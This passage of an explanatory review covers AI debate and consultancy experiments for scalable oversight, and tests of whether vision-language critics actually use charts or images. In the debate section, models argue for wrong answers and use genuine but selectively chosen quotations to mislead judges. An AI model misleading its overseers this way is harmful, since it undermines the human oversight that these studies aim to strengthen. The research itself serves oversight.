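Making debaters more persuasive, for example by choosing the best of more drafts, raised the judge's accuracy, while doing the same with consultants lowered it. A skilled debater with the right answer can expose an opponent's weak evidence, but a skilled consultant with the wrong answer has no opponent to challenge it.

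These models date from 2023, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

### Genuine quotations that mislead

Suppose that the hidden text is the city's annual report on its museums. The question is whether the maritime museum had more or fewer visitors in 2025 than the city had planned for. A consultant assigned the answer "fewer" quotes two sentences from the report:

- "The city planned for 150,000 visitors a year."
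- "The maritime museum welcomed 90,000 visitors in 2025."

The program marks both as verified, and the judge concludes that the museum fell 60,000 visitors short. A careful judge might ask whether the museum was open all year. The consultant could reply with another genuine sentence, "The museum is open every day of the year," which describes its opening hours.

An opponent can rebut this with one more quotation from the report: "The museum opened to the public on 1 July." At 150,000 visitors a year, the city could expect about 75,000 in six months, so 90,000 is more than planned. The consultant quoted the report accurately, but the judge could not interpret the quotations correctly without the opening date.

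The first debater could still reasonably object that a museum attracts unusually large crowds in its first summer, so half of the annual figure is too low a target. The judge can now weigh that objection. But if the opponent overlooks the sentence about July, the debate will mislead the judge much as the consultant did.

Khan and colleagues examined all 161 wrong verdicts by human judges in their main test. In 74% of the wrong verdicts on consultancies, the judge had failed to get the decisive evidence out of a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. In 67% of those on debates, the debater arguing for the right answer had chosen its quotations badly. Judges would make fewer of these errors with better debaters but more of them with better consultants.

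An opponent helps critique mainly because it has an incentive to report what the other side left out. An assistant that had the museum chart and was told to attack the paragraph would have good reason to mention the July opening.

### Human debaters and earlier null results

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested the same arrangement with people in every role. Twelve of the 19 participants belonged to New York University's debate team. Judges could ask questions and decide when to stop, but each extra round slightly reduced their score. They chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies.

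The difference is only moderately strong evidence for debate. It was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but the researchers added consultancy partway through the study, so the mix of participants differed between the two conditions.

When GPT-4 argued in place of humans, debate lost its advantage over consultancy, and human judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges. As a consultant, it left them with the right answer 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong one, but only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. Human consultants arguing for the wrong answer fooled judges 40% of the time. GPT-4 also debated poorly, and 35% of the text it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. An opponent adds little if the other side cannot mislead the judge or if the opponent brings no new evidence.

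Two earlier studies found no benefit from arguments even when humans wrote them. In the first, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 194 online workers had 90 seconds with each story. Sometimes they also received short passages that writers had selected to support each answer, with or without the writers' arguments. The passages made the workers more accurate, but adding the arguments did not improve accuracy further.

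The second study, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added counter-arguments. Under its standard scoring rules, judges were right 74.8% of the time with the passages alone and 72.2% with the passages, arguments and counter-arguments, a difference that was not significant.

These judges could look at the story, but only for a limited time, so they depended less on the writers than judges in the later experiments did. The exchanges were also shorter, and judges could not ask questions. The lack of questions is probably not the explanation, though, because Khan and colleagues found that human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters.

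The most important difference between the studies is what they compared. In the two studies by Parrish and colleagues, even the judges who saw no arguments had passages supporting both answers, so the studies measured what arguments add to evidence. Khan and colleagues compared debate with a single consultant and with no help at all, so judges who saw a debate gained the other side's evidence and arguments at the same time.

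### Access or argument

A verified quotation lets the judge read part of the story, so if the judge does better after a debate, the quotations alone might explain the improvement. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, raise this concern about the QuALITY experiments. They add that a tool for checking quotations may not be available when people have to supervise more capable AI systems.

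In a further test, Khan and colleagues gave model judges only quotations, only arguments, or both. The judges were most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Adding arguments to the quotations lowered accuracy because free text gave the side arguing for the wrong answer more opportunity to mislead.

Seeing more of a text does not necessarily make a judge more accurate. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, human consultants revealed an average of 5.8% of the story, or about 1,600 characters, while human debaters revealed 3.5%, or about 970. Judges were still less accurate in consultancies, so the choice of passages must matter more than the amount of text.

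*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, by Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), separates the possible causes. The researchers trained a small Llama 3 model to argue about QuALITY stories and a version of GPT-4-Turbo to judge. Besides debate and ordinary consultancy, they tested two arrangements in which each answer had its own consultant and neither consultant saw the other's arguments.

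| What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately, with the results averaged | 72% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged together | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Judges were 9 points more accurate with debate than with a single consultant, but 7 of those points came from hearing both sides, without either responding to the other. The other 2 points may not come from rebuttal either, because only the debaters had trained against an opponent, and during training they began to quote more from the story while the consultants quoted less. One-round debates, in which neither side could respond to the other, were as accurate as two-round debates.

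The objection is right that, for now, much of the benefit comes from quotations and little from rebuttal. Small models may be bad at rebuttal, and stronger ones could gain more from an exchange. In the museum example, the sentence about July would correct the judge's mistake even if the opponent quoted it without comment. But it does not follow that any access to the source would help as much. A consultant with the wrong answer also quotes genuine text, but selects it to support that answer. The judge benefits from seeing passages chosen by two sides with opposite aims.

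A simpler arrangement might therefore work nearly as well. One model could quote the passages that best support a description and another the passages that most damage it, with neither adding arguments. Genuine quotations can still mislead if the second model misses the decisive one. Both sides can easily find support, as in a debate that Arnesen and colleagues print about why a family is travelling through space. One debater quotes a woman's plans to have many children as proof that the family are missionaries, and the other quotes the grandfather's boast about his hundred million dollars as proof that they want to make money. Both quotations are genuine, but neither settles the question.

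### Other texts, images and more honest experts

Kenton and colleagues tested whether the results hold beyond QuALITY. They used nine sets of questions, with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro as debater and four models of different strength as judges. In three of the sets, they hid a text from the judge. The text was a QuALITY story, a Wikipedia article or an expert's explanation of the answer to a difficult science question.

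When the text was hidden, three of the four judges were more accurate with debate than when they answered without help. The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did no better. All four were most accurate when they could read the text, so giving the judge the source, when possible, is better than arranging a debate about it.

Five other sets hid nothing and covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and general knowledge. Here the results were mixed:

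- GPT-3.5 did better after a debate than without one.
- Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference.
- Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse.

Gemini 1.5 Pro judged debates between copies of itself, which had no information that it lacked. When a text is hidden from the judge, the debaters always have information to contribute.

The last set contained questions about images, and debate again made no significant difference. The judge could see the images too, so the result does not show whether debate would help with a hidden image. Evidence from an image is also harder to verify than evidence from a text. For the museum chart, a program could check the wording of the note about July with a text search, but it would need the data behind the chart to check a claim that the science museum's bar reaches 280,000. Without that data, if one debater said 180,000 and the other said 280,000, the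 judge would be no better placed than Theia's judge was with the boat and the aircraft.

Consultancy is also an unusually weak alternative to debate, because the researchers make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. A model asked for an honest report would be wrong much less often. Kenton and colleagues therefore also tested consultants that chose which answer to argue for. On questions where a text was hidden from the judge, these consultants chose correctly 88% of the time, so a judge who always believed them would be right equally often.

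For hidden texts, judges were more accurate with such a consultant than with a debate in which one side had chosen its own answer, but they found the consultant about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. In debates, they noticed far more of the wrong choices but also rejected more of the right ones. A user with a generally reliable reader may therefore get more right answers from a single report than from a debate. Debate is more useful when the reader is often wrong or has a reason to deceive, or when a missed error would be especially harmful.

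### Judges who lack knowledge

A judge can also depend on others because it does not know a subject, even when no document is hidden from it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this with newer models in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. The debaters had no special text. Judges chose between two statements before and after reading a debate.

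Among human judges, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy did not improve accuracy, which was 51.3% before and 48.8% after. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of statistical significance (p = 0.068).

The human judges in the debate group started below the 50% accuracy they would have reached by guessing. The researchers had arranged for about half of the judges to begin with a false belief about the general topic. If debate had merely made everyone give up their beliefs and guess, accuracy would have risen by 8.7 points, more than half of the actual 16.3-point gain. The people who heard a consultant started at about 50% and could not have gained anything this way, so the comparison between debate and consultancy is weaker than it looks.

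The difference between people and models may also depend on the task. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that after debates about disputed factual claims, people judged with 70.1% accuracy and GPT-4o with 69.8%.

None of this shows how well current models would judge debates about a hidden source. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 already knew most of the answers, so a debate could add little and could easily lower their accuracy. With a hidden story, they would start near 50% accuracy and have much more room to improve. They would also have verified quotations, which the debates by Carro and colleagues lacked.

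If the fall in Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy is not due to chance, it points to a risk for critics without a source, which is that debaters can talk a judge out of a correct answer. Suppose the critic of the museum paragraph has noticed the faulty total, but an assistant who has the chart insists that the paragraph has no errors. The critic should keep to its finding because it can check the addition itself, but it has only the assistants' word for the height of the science museum's bar.

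## Testing whether a critique depends on the source

A critic may write that the science museum's bar reaches 280,000 because it read the chart, or because it noticed the faulty total and guessed which figure was wrong. Source ablation can help tell these cases apart. The tester runs the critic again without the source and looks at what changes. The image reliance score of Zou and colleagues does this for a judge's overall accuracy. For a written critique, the tester has to compare individual remarks and also run the critic with a wrong source of the same kind.

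### Three runs on the museum chart

For the museum paragraph, the test could work like this:

1. Ask for a critique of the paragraph with the right chart attached.
2. Send the same request without a chart.
3. Send it with a chart of another city's four museums, which has the same design but different bars.
4. Repeat each run several times and count how often each remark appears.
5. Have someone with the right chart check which remarks are true.

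The request in step 2 should not mention that the chart is missing, because the model may then answer differently, as GPT-5.1 did in guess mode.

The next table uses invented numbers to show what ten runs of each kind might produce. In the other city's chart, the science museum's bar reaches 350,000, the axis starts at zero and there is no note.

| Remark | Right chart | No chart | Wrong chart | True of the right chart? |
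|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four figures do not add up to the total | 10 | 10 | 10 | Yes |
| The science museum's bar reaches 280,000 | 8 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| The science museum's bar reaches 350,000 | 0 | 0 | 7 | No |
| The paragraph omits the note about July | 6 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| The vertical axis starts above zero | 5 | 0 | 5 | No |

The remark about the total does not depend on the chart, but it is correct and useful. The remarks about the science museum's bar match whichever chart the critic receives, which is good evidence that the critic reads the bars. The July remark appears only when the chart includes the note.

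Apparently any bar chart can prompt this critic to produce a complaint about the axis. The complaint appears in half of the critiques written with the right chart, just as often in those written with a different chart, and in none written without a chart. It is false of both charts. A tester who compared only the runs with the right chart and with no chart would wrongly conclude that the complaint was based on what the right chart shows.

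Repeated runs matter because a model's output can vary even when its input does not. De Curtò, Plasencia and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control*, measured this variation in models that steer simulated cars and drones from images. One model changed its decision in 79% of cases when the researchers sent it the same real image twice, and in 77% when they replaced the real image with a plain grey one. The grey image therefore had no effect beyond the model's ordinary inconsistency. Without the repeated run, the 77% figure would have looked like strong dependence on the image.

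A tester should therefore subtract the changes that occur when the input stays the same. The critic will also word the same remark differently each time, so a person or another model has to decide which remarks match. Mistakes in matching can make a critique look more or less dependent on its source than it is.

### What a run without the source can miss

Comparing a model's answers with and without an image captures every effect of adding the image, including effects unrelated to its content. *It's Not What the Image Shows* measured such effects with 200 sentences containing phrases such as "kicked the bucket", which can be literal or figurative. Thirteen models, instructed to ignore any image, labelled how each phrase was used in its sentence. Adding an image that matched the sentence's meaning changed 20.5% of the labels, and adding one that showed the opposite meaning changed 19.4%. When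 the two images led to different labels, only 37% of the differences were toward the meaning shown. Someone who compared only the matching image with no image might have concluded that the models were using its content.

In that experiment the right behaviour was to ignore the image, whereas a critic of the museum paragraph should use the chart. But the same effect could explain remarks like the one about the axis.

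A model can also react to a blank image without reading real ones. De Curtò and colleagues found that one driving model gave unusable answers to 54 of 144 blank images but only 1 of 144 real ones. Among its usable answers, the blank images made no difference to the decision. The small model in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* trained only on correct and blank images is a clearer case. It would have passed any test with blank images but failed on most wrong images.

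A model's response also depends on whether the material is degraded, missing or altered. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), models could answer "unknown". Gemma-12B, an open model from Google, did so for 78% of images degraded with noise but almost never when there was no image. In another test, the researchers replaced the object that a question asked about with a different one, and six models still answered "yes" in 27% to 63% of cases.

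The wrong source should closely resemble the right one. A critic could reject a photograph of a receipt at a glance, but it has to read the bars of a museum chart to notice that the chart does not fit the paragraph. If the wrong source is too similar, however, it may support the same remark, since another city's science museum might also have had 280,000 visitors. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* checked its training images for this problem and found that only 2 of 3,000 wrong images from the same field plausibly showed what the question asked about.

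### Photo critiques with the right photo, the wrong photo and none

In *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?*, Ghiasvand, Amirizaniani and colleagues (2026) applied all three conditions to written feedback. Nine models critiqued the photographs in 500 posts from a Reddit forum where photographers ask for criticism. The models always received the post's title and text, together with the right photo, a photo from another post or no photo.

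The researchers then measured how similar each critique was to three that people had written about the right photo. The measure converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its content, then scores the similarity of the lists, with 1 as the maximum. The table shows the results for four of the models under the study's main prompt.

| Critic | Right photo | No photo | Wrong photo |
|---|---|---|---|
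| GPT-5.5 | 0.651 | 0.579 | 0.541 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.634 | 0.541 | 0.527 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.624 | 0.600 | 0.516 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 0.598 | 0.603 | 0.513 |

Across all models and prompts, the right photo raised the similarity between the models' critiques and the human ones by an average of 0.104 compared with a wrong photo, but by only about 0.03 compared with no photo. The models evidently responded to what the photos showed, since a wrong photo made their critiques less similar to the human ones. But their critiques were nearly as similar when they had only the title and text of the post. The newest models gained most from the right photo, while LLaVA-1.6 did slightly better without a photo.

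Every model did worse with a wrong photo than with no photo, whichever prompt was used. In *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026), where models rated words for qualities such as concreteness, mismatched images also generally caused larger errors than no image. The gap between results with the right source and the wrong one therefore combines the help from the right source with the harm from the wrong one, and separating the two requires a run without a source.

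The similarity measure is too coarse to show which remarks depended on the photo. "The horizon is tilted" and "the horizon is level" would count as similar because they are about the same thing. Human critiques of the same photo had a similarity of 0.514 to one another, lower than the models reached without seeing the photo. The human figure is slightly too low for a fair comparison, because each human critique had two others to match instead of three. The models probably scored higher partly because they covered almost every usual topic, which makes a critique resemble most others whether or not its remarks fit the photo. Under the main prompt, more than 97% of the models' critiques mentioned composition, compared with 48% of the human ones.

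The study also reports how often models declined to write a critique when the photo was missing, which is rarely measured. Kimi-K2.6 declined for 11.0% of the posts, and the other models declined for between 0.2% and 1.2%. The models therefore almost always attempted a critique without the photo. The share of posts they critiqued is not quite a mirage rate, because a critique could stick to the post's text or admit some doubt.

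### Benchmark scores without images

Most research on removing images has used multiple-choice questions, where an answer key replaces the work of checking remarks. Asadi and colleagues tested four models on six benchmarks, three medical and three general, and calculated

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy when they had no images. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks towards the upper end.

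These percentages are hard to interpret because guessing alone produces a substantial score. On questions with four options, guesses are right 25% of the time, so a model that is 80% accurate with images and guesses without them has a mirage score of 25 / 80, or 31%. With two options, the score would be 50 / 80, or 63%. One of the medical benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions, so its mirage score would be above 50% even if the wording of the questions contained no clues to the answers.

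The chance-corrected ratio from the discussion of judges removes this effect by subtracting the chance level from both accuracies. Asadi and colleagues report enough figures to calculate it for three of their benchmarks. MicroVQA covers microscopy and MedXpertQA covers medicine, both with five options per question. MMMU-Pro covers 30 academic subjects and has four options per question.

| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images | Mirage score | Corrected for chance |
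|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% | 25% |
| MedXpertQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 31% |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 45% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% | 35% |

Without images, GPT-5.1 still achieved about half of its above-chance accuracy after the correction, and Gemini 3 Pro achieved between a quarter and a third. The models clearly get a good deal of their accuracy from the text of these questions, but less than "70% to 80%" suggests.

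Two rows also conflict with a central claim of the paper, that every model's accuracy without images was greater than its gain from adding them. On MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points with them. On MedXpertQA, it scored 37.9% without images and gained 39.9 points with them. Perhaps the rows and the claim are based on different runs.

How much a model can answer from the text alone depends heavily on the subject. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, five models answered questions from ten fields with and without images, and the images raised accuracy by 1.2 to 77.3 percentage points, depending on the field. A tester therefore cannot assume that a critic that needs the image in one field also needs it in another.

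### A text-only model for chest X-rays

Asadi and colleagues then tested how well a model could do using only text. They trained a text-only version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large benchmark of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, with the images removed. On test questions it had not seen, it beat every model in the comparison that had access to the images, including some at least a hundred times larger, and on average it beat radiologists by more than 10%. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the benchmark's own.

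The base model came out about nine months before the benchmark, so it probably had not seen the test questions in its original training. It must have learned patterns in how the questions and answers were written, such as which options tend to be correct.

The result undermines the benchmark, but it does not show that reading text is a better way to interpret X-rays. The model was trained on 100,000 questions from the same collection. The radiologists were not, and they might also have improved after studying that many examples with the answers. The patterns the model learned might not hold for reports from another hospital or questions by another author, and a text-only model would have nothing else to rely on.

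A critic could learn similar habits. If the descriptions in a training set often confuse left and right, a model can raise its score by questioning the stated side in every description. To measure how much a sighted critic gains from its images, researchers could train a text-only model on the same descriptions and critiques. That model's score would be a stricter comparison than the sighted critic's own score without images, because training without images pushes a model to rely on any useful cues in the text.

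### Removing questions that models answer without images

If some questions are answerable from the text, one remedy is to delete them. Asadi and colleagues call their method for this B-Clean:

1. Every model in the comparison answers the whole benchmark without images.
2. The tester removes each question that at least one model answered correctly.
3. As an optional step, a text-only model trains on the benchmark's own patterns, and the tester also removes the questions it can answer.
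4. The models answer the remaining questions with images.

The researchers applied B-Clean without the optional step to GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. B-Clean left 23% of the questions in MicroVQA, 26% in MedXpertQA and 25% in MMMU-Pro.

These figures do not mean that three quarters of the questions are answerable from their text. If three models guess independently among five options, the chance that at least one of them is right is

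1 − (4/5)³ = 0.488

so luck alone would remove about 49% of the questions from a flawless benchmark. With four options, it would remove 58%. Adding models makes this worse, and ten guessing models would remove 89% of a five-option benchmark.

The overlap between the models' correct answers also suggests that many removals were specific to one model. Without images, the three models answered 43.8%, 44.9% and 32.1% of the MicroVQA questions correctly. If their successes had been independent, B-Clean would have removed 79% of the questions, close to the 77% it did remove. A question whose wording gives away the answer should usually be easy for several models, which would increase the overlap and lower the share removed. On MMMU-Pro, the same calculation gives 85%, but B-Clean removed 75%, so the models' successes overlapped more there.

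A tester could reduce the effect of luck by asking each question several times with the options in a different order. A model guessing at random among five options would be right three times in a row only 0.8% of the time.

Deleting questions also changes what kind of questions are left. GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% on the full MicroVQA to 15.4% on the cleaned version. If it had been unable to see the images, it should have scored around 20%, the rate expected from guessing. With only 240 questions left, though, guessing would produce a score this low about one time in twenty.

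The filter itself may explain this. A model that ignores its images and always gives the answer the text suggests would score zero on the cleaned benchmark, because B-Clean removes every question on which that answer is right. The filter keeps questions whose text cues point to a wrong option and removes those whose cues point to the right one, so the cleaned benchmark understates how well a model that relies partly on text can use images. GPT-5.1 answered about 75% of the removed questions correctly when it had the images, and it may well have used them for many of those answers.

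Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the cleaned scores as absolute and recommend using them only to compare the models that took part in the cleaning. They also report that the ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks. On the cleaned MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook GPT-5.1 by 1.1 points, or about five questions, and on MedXpertQA, GPT-5.1 moved ahead by about ten questions. Differences that small could easily be due to chance.

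The same filter would be a poor way to evaluate critiques, because discarding every remark that some critic made without seeing the chart would remove the correct remark about the total. It makes more sense to keep such remarks and count them separately.

### Looking inside the model

All these tests compare outputs. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) instead asked whether a model's internal states show that an answer given with an image is not based on the image.

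They first needed examples of such answers. A model answered each question with and without its image, and the researchers labelled the answer given with the image as follows:

- It was mirage-like if both runs produced the same answer in similar words. The measure of similarity compares the words in the two responses, and the score had to exceed 0.7.
- It was non-mirage-like if the model had expressed uncertainty about the missing image or said that it could not answer without it.
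- In all other cases the label was "ambiguous", and the researchers left the answer out.

GPT-4o-mini also reworded each question four times. The researchers looked for questions where some wordings led to a mirage-like answer and others to a non-mirage-like one. Pairing these answers keeps the image the same and the question nearly the same, so a classifier cannot separate them by topic.

While a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that tries to predict the label from these numbers. The main type calculates

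p(mirage-like) = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations, w and b are values that the probe learns, and σ converts the result into a probability. A second type uses the difference between the activations with and without the image. For comparison, the researchers trained a text classifier on the words of the answers.

The table shows the accuracy of probes trained on the model's residual stream, using the matched pairs from all three benchmarks together. Random guessing would be 50% accurate.

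| What the classifier receives | Ovis2.5-2B | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|
| The words of the answer | 64.9% | 52.2% |
| Activations with the image | 72.2% | 61.2% |
| Difference between activations with and without the image | 91.8% | 77.4% |

On VQA-RAD alone, the difference probes reached 97.4% and 96.0%. Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that there are two kinds of mirage: one in which the model answers from the text and ignores the image, and another in which it forms an internal representation of an image that is not there. They hypothesize that the second kind dominates in VQA-RAD, where the questions contain few clues.

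The difference probes could achieve their high accuracy without detecting anything about how the model used the image. The labels come from comparing the responses with and without the image, and the probes receive activations from the same two runs. Those activations will differ little if the model wrote almost the same answer both times, and a lot if, without the image, it replied that no image was available. A probe could predict the label from that difference alone. The text classifier does not rule this out, because it saw only the answer given with the image. Anyone who has both responses can also compare them directly, without a probe.

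The probes that use only activations with the image avoid this problem, but their lead over the text classifier is modest. Ben-Levi and colleagues write that these probes beat the classifier for every model, benchmark and part of the network, but their results include an exception. For Ovis2.5-2B on MedXpertQA, one set of probes reached 63.3% and the text classifier reached 66.7%. That comparison used only 18 training examples, so neither figure is reliable.

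The label is also only a proxy for ignoring the image, as the researchers acknowledge. A model might guess "no pneumonia" without an X-ray, because most such questions have that answer, then examine the real X-ray and correctly give the same answer. The method would label the second answer mirage-like even though the model used the image. Conversely, a model that admits it cannot answer without an image may still ignore the image when it has one. The researchers tried two other labelling rules and rejected them because the probes became less accurate. Choosing rules this way favours those whose labels a probe can predict, which may not be those that best identify ungrounded answers.

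The label would suit critiques even less. A good critique of the museum paragraph would discuss the total, the grammar and the order of ideas in much the same words with or without the chart. If the critique written with the chart also corrected the science museum's figure in one sentence, the overall similarity between the two could still be above 0.7.

### Evidence about a single critique

Most of these methods were designed to assess models or benchmarks, but a user usually wants to assess a single critique. The table shows what each method can establish.

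| Test | About one critique or answer | About a model or benchmark | Material tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, missing and wrong source | Which remarks recur without the right source | How much a critic's output depends on its source | Photo critiques, compared as whole texts |
| Mirage score | Nothing | How much accuracy remains without images | Multiple-choice and other short questions |
| B-Clean | Nothing | How the tested models compare on the questions that remain | Multiple-choice questions |
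| Probes on activations | A fallible estimate of whether the answer is mirage-like | Whether activations carry information about the label | Answers to questions |

Only the first test has been used on written feedback here, and Ghiasvand and colleagues did not compare individual remarks or check whether they were true. The photo critiques were also largely about taste, whereas a remark about the height of a bar is either right or wrong.

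If a remark in a critique appears only when the critic has the right chart, the chart probably prompted it. A remark that also appears without the chart is harder to interpret, because the critic could have produced it from the text but may still have checked it against the chart. More runs without the chart make the test more reliable. If a critic makes a remark in half of these runs, a single run will miss it half the time, but five runs will all miss it only about 3% of the time.

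Probes would give many false alarms where mirages are uncommon. Suppose 10 of 100 answers are mirage-like and a probe classifies 72% of each kind correctly, about the accuracy for Ovis2.5-2B. It will flag about 7 of the 10 and 25 of the other 90, so more than three quarters of its flags will be wrong. Probes also require access to activations, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not give to ordinary users. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* tried the method as a filter on answers to blank and wrong images. The filter left a mirage rate of 13.1%, compared with 6.4% for a model trained to decline, and accuracy on correct images was also lower (39.4% against 50.6%).

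*Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) describes a different kind of check, which sorts each image as related to the question, unrelated, or blank or noisy, and withholds the answer if the image is unsuitable. Across 14 models, this reduced mirage rates from a range of 57.3% to 75.0% down to 7.5%, and the sorting was correct 83.5% of the time. Such a filter could stop a critique of the museum paragraph when the upload contains a receipt, but it won't catch a critic that receives the right chart and still invents a remark about the axis.
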